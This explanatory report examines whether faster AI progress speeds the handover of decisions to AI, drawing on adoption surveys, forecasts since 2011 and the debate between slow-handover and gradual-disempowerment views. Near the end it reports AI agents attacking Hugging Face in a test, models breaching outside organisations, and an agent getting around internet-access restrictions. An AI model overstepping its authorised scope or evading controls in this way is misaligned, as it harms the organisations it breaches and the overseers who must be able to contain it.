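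## Does faster AI progress make society hand over decisions faster?

Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, people aren't necessarily handing over decisions twice as fast. A new model affects a decision only after a company builds it into a product, people start using it and, in an organisation, managers change who has the final say. A delay at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

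### From a model to a decision

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a similar scheme of capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a capability, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps with AI as early adoption. Adaptation covers the slower changes to organisations and laws.

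A new AI capability can be available for months before many people use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT's first reasoning model in September 2024, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used such a model on any given day, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that figure covered only the free version and put the share among Plus subscribers at 7%. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made ChatGPT switch to a reasoning model automatically when a question seemed to need one. Altman soon reported that the shares had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. Most of these people began using reasoning models only when ChatGPT started choosing the model for them.

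Adaptation tends to take much longer. In early factories, a single steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners had to place machines where the shafts reached. When electric motors arrived in the late nineteenth century, many owners replaced the big engine with a big motor and gained little. The large gains came around the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to follow the order of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar reorganisation.

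An institution can also change who decides without waiting for any new capability. Australia's government did so with Robodebt, which needed only division.

### How quickly people and firms have taken up AI

Surveys measure the adoption step fairly well if the question's wording stays the same. The table compares how fast several kinds of use have grown.

| What the survey counted | Earlier share | Later share | Points a year |
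|---|---|---|---|
| American adults with a smartphone | 35% (May 2011) | 46% (February 2012) | 15 |
| American adults who use ChatGPT | 34% (early 2025) | 44% (February 2026) | 10 |
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 45% (2024) | 55% (2025) | 10 |
| American firms that use AI in any business function | 18% (late 2025) | 22% (eight months later) | 6 |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | 13 |

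The first two rows come from Pew. Smartphones spread faster after 2011 than ChatGPT has recently, starting from about the same share, even though a phone costs money and ChatGPT has a free version. The gap may be smaller than it looks because Pew narrowed its ChatGPT question in 2026, as it did its question on chatbots in general, as Gottfried and colleagues note.

ChatGPT's growth is also a rough test of whether faster progress brings faster adoption. Pew found that 23% of adults had used it in February 2024. The share rose by 11 points over the next year and by 10 the year after. Epoch AI's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, but adoption did not speed up. This is only one product in one country, and growth might have slowed without the better models.

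Most users may not need a better model. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI found that improvements to its models mattered little to the average ChatGPT user. Someone who asks who the oldest president was gets the same answer from an old model. Better models may not attract many people who don't use chatbots either. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and only 5% thought it highly likely that they would start within a year. Some non-users did worry about accuracy, which better models could improve.

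OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. The number doubled in the eight months to October 2025, then grew by an eighth in the next four. A person who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as one who consults ChatGPT about every decision.

The claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies comes mainly from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). They measured each technology's spread from the release of its first mass-market product. For personal computers, that was the IBM PC, released in August 1981 (St. Louis Fed, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*). By this measure, generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the PC did, and faster than either the PC or the internet when use at home is included. The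 10-point rise in the table comes from their follow-up, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025).

People who wanted a PC in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine and wait for useful software, whereas anyone with a phone or laptop could open ChatGPT the day it came out. The comparison shows that people can now try a new technology quickly, but it doesn't show that they rearrange their work any faster. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. Bick and his co-authors estimated that workers used it during 1% to 7% of all working hours.

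Figures for companies depend even more on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. Late that year the bureau began asking about use in *any* business function, including marketing, and the share was soon about 18%. A chart that joins the two series shows a sudden jump, mostly because of the new wording. On the new question alone, the share reached 22% eight months later, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

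The Census Bureau counts each firm once, whether it is a corner shop or a national bank. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* reports that about 30% of businesses with more than 250 employees use AI. It contrasts this with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 88% of respondents, mostly at large firms, said their organisation had used AI in at least one function.

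The figures on agents come from *The state of AI in 2026* by McKinsey, which sells advice on AI. Agents can act without asking, so these figures come closer to measuring a handover of decisions, but a company that is scaling up agents may still have staff approve everything they do. The share of McKinsey's respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, a regional survey published in July 2026, most firms expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year, though many expected to need different skills.

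### Widespread but shallow

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which ones they did and which ones they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. But the share of workers using it didn't exceed 70% in any task, and was below half in most.

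The researchers then compared actual use with "exposure scores", which other economists had created to predict which work AI would affect most. Individual scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations. If capability alone determined adoption, good scores would explain most of the differences. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. People with a lot of freedom in how they work used it more. Some of the scores date from before ChatGPT and may be poor measures of what AI can do now, so obstacles at work may not fully explain the weak match.

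Bick and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, and that using it at work seems to lead people to use it at home. If people mainly need time to learn how to use AI, they will keep finding more uses for it even if the models stop improving. Researchers could then easily mistake the delayed effect of old models for a response to new ones.

### The case for a slow handover

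Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects on society depend on deployment, and that capability is only the first of many steps. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, and they compare its likely importance to that of electricity, but they think most of the limits lie outside the technology. For example, US air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a more capable model would not change that by itself.

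Medicine is one of their main examples. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes, which doesn't hand over medical decisions. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Malpractice claims, professional codes and rules on medical devices give doctors good reason not to let a chatbot decide.

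Their original 2025 essay also argued that businesses have commercial reasons to keep control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable and companies that hand over too much lose out to competitors. The two researchers admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without people. They also describe their view as partly a recommendation, because liability and regulation slow the handover only if governments keep them in place.

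Epoch AI's index, which measures capability on tests, has kept rising quickly while fewer than a quarter of American firms use AI. This casts doubt on one part of the argument, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises this way: each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because developers need feedback from real use. The claim may still hold for work that needs experience of a particular workplace.

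### The case for an accelerating handover

The idea that people will drift into dependence is older than modern AI. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions simply because the results were better, without anyone needing to seize power or deliberately give it up. Eventually society would become too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would be suicidal. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was dismayed to learn who wrote it, but he thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

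History gives reason to doubt the drift argument's assumption that people hand over decisions once machines decide better than they do. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts, yet most institutions kept relying on the experts. Kentucky's judges largely returned to their old habits after the state required them to consider a risk score.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger mechanism, competition. If AI can make faster and better decisions about investments or supplies, a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Managers who would prefer to keep control may then have to give it up or lose their company. States face similar pressure from rival states, for example in defence, and none of this requires an AI system to seek power.

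The handover could then become hard to undo. If firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so fewer people can do the work even before AI can. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits lobbying against limits on it. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that asking the state to share the wealth would not necessarily help, because people would then get their income from a state that no longer depended on them.

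All this requires AI that can replace people in nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people still make most economic decisions and that software has taken over only a small part, such as product recommendations and some trading. Their paper is mainly an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how quickly people are handing over decisions.

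### When a human check stops paying

The two sides disagree about whether competition pushes companies to hand decisions to software or to keep people checking them, but both could be right at different times. Suppose an insurer pays an employee €5 to check each claim after its software has assessed it. The software gets one claim in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer €1,000. If the employee catches every mistake, the check saves an average of €10 per claim, so an insurer that dropped it would lose money, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

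Suppose a better model gets only one claim in 500 wrong. The check now saves €2 per claim but still costs €5. A rival that drops it can charge €3 less per claim, which is the kind of competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues expect. If a court then makes insurers pay €5,000 for each mistake, the check saves €10 per claim again, and insurers have reason to bring it back.

In this example, faster AI progress means that the check sooner costs more than it saves, unless the law makes mistakes more expensive for the insurer. The insurer also needs to know the error rate, which may be hard to measure once nobody checks the claims. A customer who wrongly goes without treatment may suffer far more than €1,000 of harm, but the insurer counts that harm only if it has to pay for it.

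Competition can push people to hand decisions to computers, as it did in share trading, where no person could keep up with the programs of high-frequency trading firms. But regulators could still restrain those firms. After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. A firm that paused on its own would have lost business to its competitors, but the rules avoided this by applying to every firm.

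A more recent example is Anthropic, which has access to its newest models before anyone else and competes fiercely with other AI companies. By its own ratings, the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, far faster than anything in the surveys of ordinary firms. But Anthropic is unusually well placed to use AI, and it can catch many coding mistakes with automatic tests before they do harm, while a hospital has no equally easy way to test a diagnosis.

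### More code, but not as much more software

Programming is a good place to look for delays after adoption, because AI has improved quickly there and programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

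Much of the extra code evidently did not reach users. Someone still has to review it, fit it into the rest of the program and decide that it is ready. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back. They also note that in fields such as law, competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race that benefits nobody. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer briefs, neither gains an advantage, but a side that stopped on its own would be at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues fear something close to this, even though the point comes from the case for a slow handover.

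The study measures output and doesn't show who made the decisions. A company could release the same amount of software as before while letting AI choose how to build all of it.

### When people trust an algorithm

People's willingness to accept a computer's judgement depends partly on whether they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen its forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

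Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice, and could then revise their guess. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved further towards it than those who thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, which reduced their accuracy.

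These results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. As AI systems improve, users will see fewer mistakes and have fewer reasons to stop relying on them. That is one way better AI could speed up the handover. However, the experiments involved simple forecasts with little at stake, so they are weak evidence of how a doctor or a judge would treat AI advice.

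Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting people make minor changes could therefore make them more willing to hand over decisions, although institutions usually offer human control as a safeguard against handing over too much.

### More use, more worry

Public opinion could slow the handover if worried people used AI less or demanded limits on it. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who are more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

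Use and concern both rose over the whole period, but at different times. Almost all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Since then overall concern has stayed at 50% to 52%, while chatbot use has grown a lot. Concern rose among adults under 30, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, but fell among those aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023 to 47%, although this older group was also using chatbots more.

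Young adults are the clearest case of people who use AI despite worrying about it. About 66% of them use chatbots and 55% are more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 21% do both, if the two surveys are comparable. This needn't be inconsistent, since a student may find a chatbot useful for an essay while fearing that AI will leave her without a job. Among adults under 30, 73% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. A student who refused to use AI would not prevent that, and might put herself at a disadvantage.

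These answers fit Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that people will notice the handover and still find it hard to stop. But worried people can also vote for limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies more on laws and liability than on personal restraint. About two thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Still, 67% have little or no confidence that the government can regulate it effectively.

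### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That makes it hard to refute, and a surprisingly capable new model would not refute it. Strong evidence against it would be hospitals letting AI make a large share of diagnoses without a doctor's review within a year or two of models becoming good enough, even though malpractice and medical device rules had not been loosened. Liability would then have failed to slow the handover in the field where they expect it to work best.

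Stable wages or employment today would not be enough to refute Kulveit and colleagues, who present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A better test is an industry with strong competition and few rules, such as online retail, once AI can make its main decisions as well as people do. If companies that kept people in charge of pricing and purchasing kept their market share for years against rivals that had handed those decisions to AI, competition would not be forcing the handover.

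Both tests require knowing who makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Answers to the Census Bureau's question about using AI in any business function don't provide either figure.

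## How did the forecasts of 2011 fare, and what is forecast now?

Comparing the 2011 forecasts of people who followed AI closely with later events shows whether the pace of progress has surprised informed people. Benchmark scores can't show this, because progress at any speed can be faster or slower than people expected.

### A poll in Oxford

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported on a questionnaire they gave out on 16 January 2011 at an Oxford conference. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Answers for the 50% date ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that it would never happen.

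Only 35 people answered, a response rate of about 41%. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre behind the survey, described the participants as experts and students from a wide range of backgrounds. Eight respondents worked in AI or robotics, eight in computer science or engineering and six in philosophy. The sample probably leaned towards early dates, because people who think human-level AI is centuries away are unlikely to spend a weekend discussing it. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that some participants had come in groups whose members presumably thought alike.

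Nobody's 50% date has arrived yet, so it is too early to judge the median of 2050. Respondents also gave a median probability of 64.5% that Watson would win at *Jeopardy!* the following month, and nobody went above 90%. Watson won, but a single win can't show that 64.5% was too low. One respondent wrote that Watson had already won, which Sandberg and Bostrom put down to confusion with a training match. But Ferrucci dates the real match to 14 January, two days before the poll, so that respondent was right, perhaps by accident.

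The questionnaire also asked what milestone would mean that human-level AI was within five years. Many answers concerned brains, such as emulating a dog's or monkey's brain in software. Others named an AI that could win an Oxford Union-style debate, or one that could do AI research as well as a person. None mentioned a program that learns from huge amounts of text, which is how today's leading models begin their training. Of the 32 people who answered a further question, 20 expected the first human-level machine to copy the brain or borrow substantially from it. Such a machine may arrive when they predicted but be built another way.

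Respondents to an earlier poll, at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), were more optimistic about timing. For example, they gave a 50% chance that an AI could pass third grade by 2030. Chatbots now do written schoolwork far beyond that level, so even these respondents were too cautious on this point.

### Allen against Kurzweil

In October 2011, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They argued against Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human capabilities around 2045, a turning point he called the singularity.

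In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that computing grows exponentially more powerful and cheaper. When one technology nears its limits, he argued, research shifts to a successor, as it did when vacuum tubes could shrink no further. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprinted his prediction that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, a number nobody can check because progress in general has no unit.

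Allen and Greaves replied that such laws "will work until they don't", and that faster chips only run today's software faster. They argued that human-level software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that work, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of extracts, also includes their point that breakthroughs come irregularly and don't arrive when predicted.

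AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, outlines Allen's argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Allen considers three routes to human-level AI: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thinks all three are unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objected that he gave no measure of how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without those measures, slow progress doesn't imply a late arrival.

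Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), has longer extracts. Kurzweil compared inventors to the molecules of a gas, which move unpredictably although the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. He also argued that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. He concluded that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come mostly from repeated patterns, which would make it much simpler to understand than Allen supposed.

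Progress since 2011 counts most clearly against Allen's claim that researchers would need to understand cognition first. A year after his essay, AlexNet learned to recognise objects in photographs from labelled examples, and language models later learned from text, without anyone having explained how the brain does either. A reader commenting on *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* recalled one of Allen's examples of AI's limits, that it could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Current chatbots can make that inference. The reader expected human-level AI soon after AI could do such things, but that hasn't clearly happened, so Allen could still be right about 2045.

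Allen was also right that progress would be irregular. AI progress sped up in about 2012 and again in 2024, both times after a change of method. His idea of a complexity brake also has some support. Bloom and his fellow economists found that steady progress in chips required more and more researchers. Companies did hire those researchers, so progress continued at a higher cost.

Kurzweil was right that computing power would keep growing and that AI could advance without much insight into the brain. His mechanism, cheaper computing, explains less of what happened, since most of the recent growth in training compute has come from higher spending. His argument about the genome remains untested because nobody has built a leading AI system by copying the brain's design.

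The blog's author mostly sided with Allen. He warned that anyone who imitated networks of neurons and then vastly expanded the model, hoping to reach human-level intelligence, would waste billions of dollars. Developers have since spent far more than that on expanding neural networks, whose units only loosely resemble real neurons. They haven't indisputably reached human-level intelligence, but much of the AI progress since 2012 came from that expansion.

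### How the experts' dates moved

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asked some when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and others when every occupation could be automated. The table gives the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of each. Most of the figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey.

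| Survey | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

These samples are far larger than the one in Oxford. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 round covered 2,778 researchers. For the next round, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and kept 1,580 responses. It did not publish the results until September 2026. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

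The wording of the questions seems to shift answers by decades, which is a reason for caution about all these forecasts. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet in 2024 respondents put the date for every occupation 56 years later than the date for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply, so respondents did not have to allow for slow adoption.

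The forecast dates for human-level AI could have moved closer without any acceleration in AI, because forecasters may have underestimated a steady pace. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thinks human-level AI is 45 steps away and expects one step a year, so she forecasts 2061. By 2024 AI has advanced 12 steps instead of eight, at a steady 1.5 a year. The remaining 33 will take another 22 years at that rate, so she now forecasts 2046, 15 years earlier than before.

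The timing doesn't fit the measured acceleration well either. The forecast date moved most between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, but the best estimate for when the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster is April 2024. In the survey taken after that, the date moved by only five years. Researchers may have been reacting to a product that made existing progress visible. Each round also polled researchers who had recently published papers, so some of the shift may come from new people entering the field.

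The change since 2011 is smaller. The Oxford median of 2050 was earlier than the 2016 survey's 2061 and only eight years later than the newest date. But the definitions differ, since doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a higher bar than substituting for them in virtually all cognitive tasks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, another questionnaire Bostrom worked on, set a lower bar by asking about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

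Sandberg noted in *What if we succeed*, slides for a later talk, that amateurs and experts were about equally good at predicting AI. He thought forecasts worked well within an era but badly when one era gave way to the next. Forecasts made just before deep learning roughly fit this pattern.

### Current forecasts and what they define

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and later checks their accuracy, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The website Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts and combines them. The table shows the most recent figures from both, beside those of AI Impacts.

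| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
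| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on knowledge and coding tests | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a simpler Turing test, does well in school mathematics and a language test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |

The institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and its experts gave that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to give the later dates less weight.

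Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, asking about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, but just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the answers show that researchers disagree even about whether AGI exists now.

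Some forecasts avoid the term AGI and extend a measured trend instead. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. The odds of success thus rose from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and if they kept multiplying at that rate, they would reach about 12 to 1, or 93%, by mid-2030. The paper forecasts success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends persist. A result counts as a success if it is minimally sufficient, so an employer might still want a person to improve it.

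The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies largely automate their own research during 2027. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. The horizon would have to double 3.3 times to grow from 16 hours to 160, roughly a working month. That would take about 14 months at the project's rate, or 21 months at the average rate since 2019. A model with that horizon would succeed only half the time on easily checked tasks of that length.

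The figures from the institute, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project all predate METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Todd then extended the trend in Anthropic's own ratings and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Leading one company's research is a much narrower milestone than AGI, and the projection is based on less than a year of data, which Anthropic's models helped to produce.

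### Will people still control decisions in 2035?

Forecasts about who makes decisions are much rarer. In *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes. Pew and Elon chose whom to invite, so the split doesn't represent experts in general. They collected the answers in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

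Many of those who said no argued that companies and governments gain power and money from controlling these systems and have little reason to share that control. They also thought convenience would lead people to accept decisions they couldn't inspect, and that the systems would be too complex and change too quickly for most users to keep up. Those who said yes replied that people have usually adapted to new technology and reshaped it when it harmed them. Some expected customers to demand control and businesses to supply it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Others expected a mixture, with people keeping control of important decisions and gladly giving it up for trivial ones.

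The question is about design, which limits what the answers can show. A navigation app that lets drivers reject any route meets the standard even if nobody ever rejects one. The no side's argument about convenience could then prove right even though the answer to the question was yes. Checking the forecast in 2035 would require observing how people use the controls, and the canvass included no measure of that.

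AI Impacts asks a related question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Because the question combines the two outcomes, the answers don't show how much of the 10% refers to people losing control while remaining alive.

### What could slow the pace

Money is the simplest limit. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in computing, 77% more than in 2025. The cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both rates continued, training's share of this investment would double every year, and a share that started at 5% would pass 100% in less than five years. One of the rates therefore has to change, although companies could delay this by moving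 chips from serving customers to training.

Chips and electricity set similar limits. Nvidia's revenue, nearly all of it from data centres, roughly doubled in the year to July 2026. If each dollar also buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the supply of computing grows about threefold a year, while the training compute of leading language models has been growing fivefold. The largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, draws about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A training run ten times as big would need several such sites or much more efficient chips, and power stations take years to build.

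Developers can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its models had breached outside organisations during tests.

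OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

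Short pauses make little difference to a yearly trend. OpenAI's version of the capabilities index had been rising 16.4 points a year, so stopping all progress for two weeks would reduce that year's gain by about 0.6 points, and the August pause covered only part of the company's training. Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before over a year that included its own pause. Shelving a release slows the progress customers see, but the developer still has the model.

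On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among developers and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman agreed to match that. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters this was not enough. He thought the companies exaggerated their need for one another's agreement, since any of them could stop on its own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

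Many researchers would welcome a slower pace. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 16% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter preferred the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI development. Because that figure combines the two policies, it's unclear from the survey how many people wanted AI to slow down.

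Irving is right that a company can stop alone, but Amodei's case for coordination is stronger if the aim is to slow AI as a whole. If the leading developer stops for six months and a rival is four months behind, the rival takes the lead after four months and progress at the frontier continues. A pause by a company in second place might not affect the frontier at all.
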